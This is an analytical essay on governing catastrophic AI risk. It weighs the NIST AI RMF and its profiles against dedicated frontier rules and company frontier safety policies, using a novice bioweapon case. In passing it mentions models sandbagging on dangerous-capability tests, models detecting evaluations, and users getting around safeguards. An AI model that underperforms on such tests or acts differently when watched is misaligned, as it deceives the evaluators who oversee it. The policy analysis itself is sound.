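# Whether general AI risk frameworks or dedicated frontier rules should govern catastrophic risk

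## The two positions and what each predicts

Governments and AI companies have started writing rules to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, but they disagree about where those rules belong. Some put them inside broad frameworks that cover all kinds of AI, from hiring software to medical devices. Others write separate rules for the few most capable models and the companies that build them. The choice determines which systems the rules cover and may affect how much attention remains for the harms AI already causes.

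The two positions differ on how to handle the risk that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Under a broad framework, the developer would include this risk in the same assessment that covers biased answers and leaks of private data. Under separate frontier rules, which would not cover uses such as hiring software, a specialist regulator would make the developer test for this specific ability before release.

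Some of this testing already happens by agreement. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, examined a new OpenAI model in the weeks before its release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one set of risky requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Which set of rules, if any, should make such a check compulsory?

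### The terms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI. US state bills usually set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Union's definition is broader and includes violations of rights and damage to the environment. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and unsafe products.

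The two terms don't quite match, since one describes how large a harm is and the other when it occurs. Catastrophic harm need not be far off. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Because the users were scientists, the episode offers little evidence about novices.

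A general framework is a law, standard or guide that covers AI risks of every kind across all sectors. Many are "risk-based", an approach that regulators also use for food and banking. In European meat inspection, for example, inspectors look for bacteria such as salmonella and examine an animal further if it shows signs of risk. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the decisions a risk-based system requires: who or what is at risk, how much risk is tolerable, how to assess it, how to sort it into categories, and which institutions and resources to assign to each category.

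A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A dedicated frontier regime is a set of rules or institutions that address catastrophic risk and apply only to these models or their developers. A nested regime is a general framework with a separate layer of duties for frontier models, as in the EU AI Act.

Any frontier rule needs a way to decide which models it covers. A compute threshold covers models whose training uses more than a set total of floating-point operations (FLOP). CSIS defines the unit as operations per second, but that would measure speed, not a total. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, so a rule can apply early, but the total is only indirect evidence of what a model can do.

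A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with building a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. This ability is hard to measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone through tasks that model the production of a virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models from mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a later pooled analysis estimated its success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the other group. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes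 both no benefit and a more than doubled success rate.

Other evidence is less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying one out. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice where 2026 models do better. The trial's null result may therefore apply only to models that developers have since replaced. Enforcing a capability threshold will require continued testing, and Bengio and colleagues warn that tests have become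 less reliable because models more often detect them.

### The case for general frameworks

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, June 2022) was an early detailed proposal for including catastrophic risk in ordinary risk management. It appeared some months before ChatGPT, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting a voluntary AI framework for every sector, and it supplied passages that NIST could add to that framework. The paper reused an existing NIST scale for rating the impact of security threats, with its wording almost intact, and added a list of factors that could lead to catastrophe for society. A company already using the scale would only have to consider its higher ratings as well.

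Their approach rests on the idea that large and small harms share causes and remedies. A system given an oversimplified goal, such as maximizing time spent on a website, may fill users' feeds with extremist content. The same mistake in a more powerful system could do much greater damage. Listing possible misuses, attacking one's own system to find weaknesses and reporting incidents all help against both large and small harms. Early advocates of frontier rules accept much of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) write that parts of their proposed safety standards would suit current AI systems too.

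A single process should also leave fewer gaps and require less duplicate paperwork. Frontier rules leave gaps by design, because they must limit which models they cover. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition, although they describe a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. They would leave such systems to other laws, which lawmakers might have to amend. A general framework would cover the system from the start.

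Another claim is that existing institutions already have authority and staff. The point about authority has some force even where a framework is voluntary, because courts and insurers may treat use of NIST guidance as a sign of due care, as Barrett and colleagues point out. The point about staff is weaker, because Barrett and colleagues wrote their passages on the assumption that NIST might not have the resources to write them itself.

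The last premise is that small harms can accumulate into large ones. Barrett and colleagues list several routes: minor harms can add up over time, rare events become likely if exposure lasts, and one model used by many hospitals, banks and employers can fail or discriminate in the same way everywhere at once. For rare events, a 1 percent chance each year, independent from year to year, comes to about 26 percent over thirty years. A regulator that watched only for sudden disasters could miss all of these. The biological weapon is different because the first success may be the catastrophe. So this premise supports broad rules for some catastrophic risks but gives little support for them on others.

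### The case for dedicated regimes

In a July 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for setting safety standards. They also proposed registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcement measures, up to licences for the riskiest models. The authors came from universities and think tanks as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

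Only a few organisations can build a frontier model. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, while running a finished model cost far less. A regulator can therefore identify every developer, which it could never do with users. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming developers will remain few. If millions of people could train such models, they write, it might make more sense to regulate use and build defences against dangerous uses.

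On this view, the danger also comes from what a model can do, before anyone has put it to a particular use. Many AI rules apply to specific settings, such as policing or power grids, so they don't cover a novice who tries to do harm with a chatbot. Anderljung and colleagues describe three problems that such rules handle badly. New abilities can appear without warning, sometimes after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Safeguards fail because people keep finding ways around them. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

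Under ordinary safety law, a regulator can recall a product after it hurts someone, and the next version is better. Anderljung and colleagues would apply their rules only to models that could do harm too serious for remedies after the fact to be enough. No company can recall model weights that strangers have copied, and a fine after an engineered pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm. There is precedent for acting before harm occurs, since the United States requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspections whether or not anything has gone wrong. But acting early means that regulators have to rely on thin evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can lock in rules that do not work and delay can leave people exposed.

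Expertise is scarce as well. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators know less than developers about frontier safety and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. It recommends starting with broad principles, supervising closely, and urgently building regulators' skills. If few people can judge a test for biological misuse, that is a reason to put them in one body rather than spread them across sector regulators. But a small body that draws its knowledge from the companies it oversees is easier for those companies to capture, a danger that Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge.

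These two early papers are closer to each other than the later debate suggests. Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier regulation as "only one part of a broader policy portfolio" and call for urgent action on the risks of current systems. Barrett and colleagues recommend supplementing the NIST framework with guidance for cutting-edge general-purpose models. Together, the two proposals look much like a nested regime. The harder disagreement is about what to write, fund and enforce when there isn't enough time or money for everything.

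### Crowding out and dilution

Crowding out is the claim that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention, money or law away from present harms. It became prominent in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, objected to its priorities. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she called ignoring active harms a "privilege" that not everyone enjoys. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who wrote the cited work with her, also criticised the letter. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023, *Bulletin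 of the Atomic Scientists*). Researchers have since run experiments on whether such warnings displace public concern about present harms.

A narrower agenda does not prove crowding out. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on the frontier, and describes itself as a complement to broader assessments, including that of a United Nations scientific panel. This is a division of labour if the panel and others take up the dropped subjects with similar resources, but Mitchell's complaint applies if nobody does.

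Dilution is the claim that catastrophic risk gets weaker treatment when it is one item in a broad framework. Barrett and colleagues made a version of this claim when they wrote that, up to early 2023, NIST had treated large-scale and catastrophic risks more as challenges for its framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. The format may be part of the reason, because organisations often rank risks by likelihood and severity, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is. Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, where neither the probability nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated. Risks without a number are easy to leave at the bottom of the list. Barrett and colleagues tried to prevent this by explicitly telling organisations not to ignore scenarios they cannot yet measure.

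Fry's second criticism concerns present harms. Deciding what counts as a risk means deciding whose interests matter, and the risk categories can leave out marginalised groups. Even a framework with a broad scope may therefore do little for people AI already harms.

Crowding out and dilution can happen together, so evidence for one does not count against the other, though people often argue as if it did. Crowding out concerns competition between issues for limited resources, while dilution concerns how well a single document addresses one issue. Suppose a country has a voluntary guide for all AI that gives extreme risks a single paragraph. Its legislature then spends the year on a frontier law, and a bill on discrimination in hiring fails for lack of time. The guide has diluted extreme risks, and the frontier law has crowded out work on a present harm.

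### What each position predicts

Each case therefore requires evidence of what happened to both extreme risks and present harms. A mention of catastrophe in a preamble counts for little compared with a duty, especially one that specifies a test, who must carry it out and what happens if the result is bad. The order of events also matters, because a government's focus on catastrophe may lead it both to pass a frontier law and to neglect discrimination, without the law causing the neglect.

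- In general frameworks, supporters of the broad approach should expect to find specific duties on extreme risks, and organisations that carry them out. Supporters of dedicated rules should expect a heading or a few sentences, with usable detail only after someone writes a separate supplement for frontier models.

- After a frontier rule or institution appears, crowding out predicts that work on present harms slows down. Bills stall, staff and money move, and subjects drop off agendas. If the case for dedicated regimes is right, that work carries on at its earlier pace under other laws and other officials.

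- A threshold should go on catching the few dangerous models, and sparing the rest, even as training methods change. That is the dedicated position's prediction. The general position predicts that dangerous systems will turn up below the line and that rule-makers will have to keep moving it.

- Dedicated rules should change what developers do: a delayed release, an added safeguard, a test that nobody would otherwise have run. If they only write down existing company practice, the argument for a separate regime loses much of its force.

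- A nested regime should protect both kinds of concern, with both layers in force and staffed. If lawmakers delay or weaken one layer to save the other, then putting them in a single law has not ended the competition between them.

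## A voluntary framework for every sector: the NIST AI RMF

On 26 January 2023 NIST published the framework that Barrett and colleagues had been trying to influence. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), covers every kind of AI system in every sector. NIST writes standards and cannot fine anyone, so organisations choose whether to use it.

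NIST's *AI RMF Core*, the part of the framework that organisations apply, lists 72 outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One outcome is that the organisation understands which laws apply to its AI, and another is that it can switch off a system that does not work as intended. Organisations may adopt all of the outcomes or only some. Privacy, fairness and environmental impact each have their own outcome, but catastrophic risk does not and has to be covered under a broader heading such as safety or security.

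### One risk, four functions

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model, and a few of its staff suspect that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Even if the developer follows NIST's list in good faith, the staff's suspicion will lead to a safeguard only if the developer carries it through all four functions.

Govern covers the whole firm. Senior executives turn applicable laws and the firm's priorities into policies, responsibilities, staff training and an inventory of AI systems. They also decide how much risk the firm will accept. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. The firm should follow any limit set by law or industry norms, and otherwise define a reasonable one. A medical device maker may find existing limits, but NIST's document has none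 for AI help with pathogens. Two firms with the same model can therefore do everything under Govern and end up with very different limits. The definition also fits catastrophic risk badly, since most of the people who would bear it don't work for the firm.

Under Map, the product team describes the model, its intended uses, its likely users and its expected costs and benefits. NIST encourages the team to consult outsiders. The team then lists possible impacts and estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each, which gives it enough information for a first decision on whether to go ahead. If the team leaves biological misuse off this list, it will probably miss it in the later steps as well, because Measure covers safety and security risks "as identified in the map function". But NIST wants firms to anticipate uses beyond the intended ones, so a careful team would include biological misuse.

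Estimating its likelihood is harder. NIST names expected use, past uses in similar settings, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data" as evidence. Few firms expect their customers to build weapons, and a first attack has no earlier incidents. An expert's judgment or a laboratory trial would count as other data, but the firm has to decide to collect it.

In Measure, the firm's specialists choose tests for the risks on the list, starting with the risks they consider most significant. People who did not build the model take part in the assessment, though they can be colleagues from another team. The firm then documents a result for each risk. For biological misuse, tests are expensive and their results are hard to interpret, as the inconclusive laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows. A firm can skip such work, because NIST asks only that it document the risks that "will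 not – or cannot – be measured". That wording covers both gaps in the science and a firm's decision to spend the money elsewhere.

Another outcome, Measure 2.6, could close this gap if the firm read the two together, but nobody outside has to check whether it did. Under Measure 2.6 the firm should demonstrate that the model is safe and that the remaining risk is within a tolerance the firm itself chose, which it can hardly do for a risk it has not measured. NIST also warns that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily a low one. NIST's newer work still leaves test design to each organisation. In August 2026 it published a draft method for building one's own AI evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from a private standards body.

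The risk may reach the Manage function without a numerical estimate. Managers then decide whether to release the model, which risks to treat first and what to do about each. NIST has them rank risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". Biological misuse ranks high on impact, but its likelihood is unknown, and a firm may have better-tested methods for dealing with biased hiring scores. If biological misuse is still a high priority, managers can mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept the risk. Insurance would transfer the financial cost but would not prevent deaths, and any firm with a high enough risk tolerance can accept the risk. The firm then documents the remaining risk for customers who acquire the model and for its end users, but people who catch an engineered virus may not belong to either group.

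However, one sentence in the explanatory half of the framework sets a strict rule. Where catastrophic risks are present, NIST writes, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. On its face, this is as strict as many of the safety policies that frontier developers later wrote for themselves. But when the rule applies depends on what counts as "present". The word could cover a 1-in-10,000 chance, or only an ability that testers have demonstrated, and the executives who want to release the model decide which. The Core also lacks the impact scale that Barrett and colleagues had offered NIST. NIST itself warns that using the framework alone will not give organisations the right incentives.

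### A firm's ranking and society's

An illustrative calculation shows why incentives matter even when everyone is honest. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the harm it would do, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose the firm has $10 billion in assets, and its model brings a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The firm also faces a 10 percent annual chance of a discrimination claim that would cost it $20 million.

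For society, the expected loss from either risk is the chance, p, times the harm, H. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so if its assets are A:

firm's expected loss = p × min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets.

| Risk | Chance per year | Harm | Society's expected loss per year | Firm's expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million | $1 million |
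| Discrimination claim | 1 in 10 | $20 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The catastrophe is fifty times as large as the discrimination claim in society's column but half as large in the firm's, so the firm deals with the claim first.

The firm ranks the two risks differently from society because its losses are capped at $10 billion. Without the cap, it would count the full $100 million expected loss from the catastrophe. The catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, so the cap makes the firm undervalue it a hundredfold, whatever its probability. The probability still affects the ranking. At 1 in 1,000, the firm's expected loss would be $10 million, and the catastrophe would rank first even with the cap. Nobody can estimate the probability well enough to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so it will be hard to contradict a manager who prefers the lower figure.

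The example fits the largest AI developers less well, because they are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A firm with $500 billion to lose would face an expected loss of $50 million a year from the catastrophe and would rank it first. But the formula assumes that the firm always pays. If there were only a 1-in-50 chance that a court would trace the disaster to the firm's model and hold the firm liable, the expected loss would fall to $1 million a year, and the discrimination claim would rank first again.

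Dilution can happen this way even if no one dismisses catastrophic risk. The managers honestly rank it by how much the firm could lose, then allocate money according to that ranking. NIST includes harm to society among the impacts to map, so a firm could rank risks by that harm instead if it wanted to.

Ordinary corporate practice makes that less likely. In October 2026 NIST published *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), draft guidance on combining technology risks of all kinds into a single company-wide profile. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), describes expressing these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can divide resources among them. Managers who take the firm's mission seriously may give catastrophe more weight than the formula does, while those who measure risk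 in dollars will get figures close to the table's last column.

The formula also gives too little weight to some present harms. If a surveillance product harms a million people slightly and none of them sues, it adds almost nothing to the firm's own expected losses. The discrimination claim ranks high because the firm expects to pay for it.

### What profiles add

A profile adapts the framework to one setting or technology, such as lending, criminal justice or large language models (examples from NIST's slides). It keeps the four functions and adds actions suited to that setting or technology.

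In July 2024 NIST published a Generative AI Profile under President Biden's executive order on AI. It suggests more than 200 actions and lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as privacy, bias and false statements that a model presents as fact. For the developer in the example, this fixes much of the weakness in Map, because the developer no longer depends on a few worried employees to raise the biological risk. The profile helps less with the later steps because, by NIST's definition, a profile is based on the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources of the Framework user". A firm can therefore consider the weapons entry and still rank it below the other eleven.

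A group at the University of California, Berkeley, went much further. All four writers of the 2022 proposal took part. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, address the developers of the most advanced models. Their version 1.1 supplies a step for most of the points where the biological risk could drop out:

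- Under Map, the developer looks for foreseeable misuse, including help with biological weapons, and considers whether the model could lead to catastrophic harm. It also sets risk limits in advance. Here Barrett and colleagues repeat NIST's sentence about ceasing development, so that it becomes part of a numbered step instead of background reading.

- Under Measure, testers attack the model in search of dangerous capabilities. The developer keeps track of important risks even if it cannot yet measure them.

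- Under Manage, the developer checks all of this again before major decisions to invest in, develop or release a model. A go/no-go decision can therefore come before the model exists.

Barrett and colleagues describe these steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile. Version 1.1 also has more on sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test for dangerous capabilities. The profile also covers present harms. Its factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic include correlated bias and discrimination as well as weapons misuse and loss of control, and developers also examine effects on fundamental rights.

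The advance limit does the most to address the worry about dilution. In the worked example, the catastrophe comes second because the firm compares it with a discrimination claim. With a limit, the firm holds the model back whenever the chance of catastrophe is too high, regardless of the other risks on its list. But the firm still chooses the limit and whether to use the profile at all. A firm whose calculations look like those in the table has little financial reason to adopt the profile or set a strict limit, and even a well-written profile doesn't change that.

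The Core offers almost nothing specific on extreme risks, and the usable detail came in a supplement for advanced models. This is closer to what supporters of dedicated rules predicted than to what supporters of general frameworks predicted. Barrett and colleagues retrospectively tested their guidance on foundation models. The test shows that the guidance can be applied, but not that any developer has acted on it, for example by delaying a release.

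Defenders of the general approach can fairly reply that the supplement takes its whole structure from the Core, and that profiles also cover the narrow systems that frontier rules leave out. For example, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a NIST profile for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems.

### Legal weight without a legal duty

A voluntary document can still change behaviour if enough people adopt its terms, and NIST's framework has spread widely. In January 2025 NIST (2025) listed Japanese and Arabic translations. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches an industry catalogue of controls to NIST's outcomes one by one. A bank, its software supplier and its auditor can all use "Measure 2.7" to mean the same check on security and resilience. Barrett and colleagues have also matched their profile to the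 EU AI Act, which should let a developer reuse part of one assessment for another set of rules. These translations and mappings are good evidence that the vocabulary is widely available, but little evidence of how many firms use it on extreme risks.

The more ambitious argument is that the framework already has some legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the US law of negligence, under which people and companies can owe compensation for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts look at customs and standards when they decide what reasonable care requires, so a plaintiff could point to NIST's framework as evidence of what the developer should have done. The consultancy KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may similarly use NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark of diligence.

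Following common practice is not a complete defence against a negligence claim. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. Learned Hand, who wrote the ruling, later turned the idea into a formula under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the chance of harm times its size.

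Hand's formula does not cap losses at the defendant's assets, so it directly addresses the problem in the worked example. Under this test, a safeguard that removed the whole risk of catastrophe would be worth up to $100 million a year, while the firm's own calculation would justify spending only $1 million. If developers expected courts to reason this way, and expected to pay, their ranking would move closer to society's.

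For the biological weapon, though, the second condition is in doubt. If a court awards $1 trillion against a firm with $10 billion, the victims cannot collect the full amount. Kierans and colleagues find the same gap in nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps an operator's liability at the available insurance without reducing the possible damage. The developer will also argue that the criminal who used the weapon is solely responsible for the deaths. Nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues propose a similar responsibility for AI developers, but it is not yet settled law.

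The looseness of NIST's text also causes trouble in court. The framework describes steps but sets no level of safety that a plaintiff could show the firm had to reach. A developer that listed a risk, documented its decision not to measure it, and then accepted it can claim to have followed the framework. But the same records would prove that the developer knew about the risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to want less in writing.

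Kierans and colleagues propose that NIST tighten the next version. Firms would document how they traded one risk against another and why, and NIST would add guidance against "strategic overlooking", the habit of ignoring uncomfortable knowledge. Researchers found this habit in Japan's nuclear industry in the period before the Fukushima disaster. A federal body could certify firms that comply, and their liability could be capped as a reward. That might work, but it would make the framework less like the voluntary guide that NIST published. As things stand, the negligence argument is most convincing for harms of ordinary size, such as injuries from an unsafe product, where the victim can identify the maker and the maker can pay.

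### The revision

A standard that courts and companies rely on should not depend too heavily on who is president. NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. Before that review, in July 2025, the White House told NIST in its *2025 AI Action Plan* to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

This instruction clearly applies to one part of the Core, its language on diversity. Govern 3 calls on firms to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, and two other outcomes call for diverse teams. The Core does not contain the words "misinformation" or "climate change". How much else NIST removes will depend on how broadly it reads the instruction. It could keep the outcomes on fairness and environmental impact, or remove them as the same subjects under other names.

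The instruction does not mention catastrophic risk, so it puts pressure on work on present harms. The White House presented the change as a defence of free speech and objectivity, and nothing in the instruction suggests that it wanted to make room for work on catastrophic risk, so this is not a case of catastrophic risk crowding out present harms.

NIST has been slow to revise the framework. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised version as future work, among resources to advance the administration's priorities. In August, more than a year after the order, a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the 2023 text described a new version as in progress. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still presented the Generative AI Profile in June 2026, although President Trump had revoked the Biden executive order that led to it in January 2025. By June 2026, the page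 no longer carried a notice about respect for international human rights that had been there in January 2025. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because agencies often clear old notices from their websites.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled the AI page it opened in 2017 *Super intelligence*, although the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NIST's guidance on AI and cybersecurity is now called the *Cyber SI Profile* and includes a definition of "Generative SI".

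Legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". The order still damages the case for a shared vocabulary. "Superintelligence" is a central term in debates about catastrophe, and most people in the field use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but NIST's new usage also covers hiring software.

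The government does most of its own work on biological risk outside the framework. CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, assesses them for chemical and biological dangers. In August 2026 the White House also finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A later administration could withdraw or rewrite either document equally easily, but outsiders will be able to compare NIST's 2023 text with whatever replaces it.

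## Rules companies wrote for themselves: frontier safety policies

NIST leaves each firm to decide how much risk it will accept. In 2023, the developers of the most capable models began to publish their decisions about catastrophic risk in frontier safety policies. These documents state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

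Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a frontier safety policy and to state at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

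### One threshold from start to finish

A frontier safety policy works as a series of if-then rules. The developer names a threat and describes the capability threshold at which a model would pose it. It tests its models against that threshold at intervals. Work continues as before unless a model reaches the threshold, in which case the developer applies stronger safeguards or holds the model back until they are in place. The developer also revises the whole policy from time to time.

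Like the advance limit in the Berkeley profile, a threshold counters dilution, because the safeguards become due whatever else is on the developer's list.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its first threshold fits the example of the novice and the biological weapon. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapon and concerns well-funded teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

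Anthropic gives no figure for "significantly", so careful readers could disagree about whether an inconclusive result, such as that of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, meets the threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide, so its policy relies more on written arguments about safety than on a pass mark.

Anthropic publishes these arguments in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models and some that only its staff can use. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. For each threat, Anthropic describes the tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

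For the novice threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen a model's exchanges with users, exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls. In a second column of the policy, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for novices but does not guarantee it.

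Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic publishes each new version with a log of changes.

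### Which risks, and whose choice

Anthropic has two other thresholds, one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and one for AI that greatly speeds up research, including research on AI itself. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cybersecurity is one of three Tracked Categories, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, explains that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

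The companies also disagree about mass manipulation. OpenAI stopped treating it as a critical risk in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, which also uses capability thresholds as triggers and calls them Critical Capability Levels. Neither company needed outside permission, and voters had no say in either decision.

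All three companies can also change their rules. Google DeepMind had already replaced its policy twice by September 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. That condition is less strict than it looks, because the rival's model may already have raised the overall risk.

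These policies mostly don't cover present harms. Anthropic says it wants to keep its scaling policy focused, and it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. That narrower scope alone does not show that attention to catastrophic risk is crowding out attention to present harms. OpenAI's decision on manipulation comes closer to showing this, because it removed a subject that affects people now from the company's most closely watched safety document.

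### What older risk management would add

Engineers and regulators had managed dangerous technologies for decades before anyone wrote a frontier safety policy. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk, gives their practice a common structure, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, applies it to AI. An organisation first defines its scope and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe each event would be, compares the result with its tolerance, and treats any risk that exceeds it. Governance continues throughout the process, with managers responsible for the risk and a separate body overseeing them.

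The main difference from a frontier safety policy lies in the evaluation step. A capability threshold describes a model, while a risk tolerance describes an outcome. An illustrative calculation shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that 20 people a year seriously try to use a model to make a weapon, and that the model gives each of them a 1-in-1,000 chance of success that they would not otherwise have. If safeguards stop a share s of these attempts, the added chance of an attack each year is about:

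20 × 1/1,000 × (1 − s)

Without safeguards, the risk is 1 in 50. A developer with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would need safeguards that stop 99.5 percent of attempts. Safeguards that stop 95 percent would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerance. Anthropic's commitment to match or exceed its first classifiers sets a minimum level of protection, but without a tolerance nobody can tell whether that minimum is enough.

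The inputs to the calculation are guesses, though. If the model gave each person only a 1-in-100,000 chance, safeguards that stopped half the attempts would meet the same tolerance. Research on novices can't yet distinguish between these cases. A developer that published a tolerance would have to choose its inputs and could choose convenient ones, but outsiders could at least see the choice and dispute it.

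*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international standards. It found that the companies often don't define risk, explain why they chose a particular threshold, or show how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. Most also say little about whether the people in charge will have enough staff and money.

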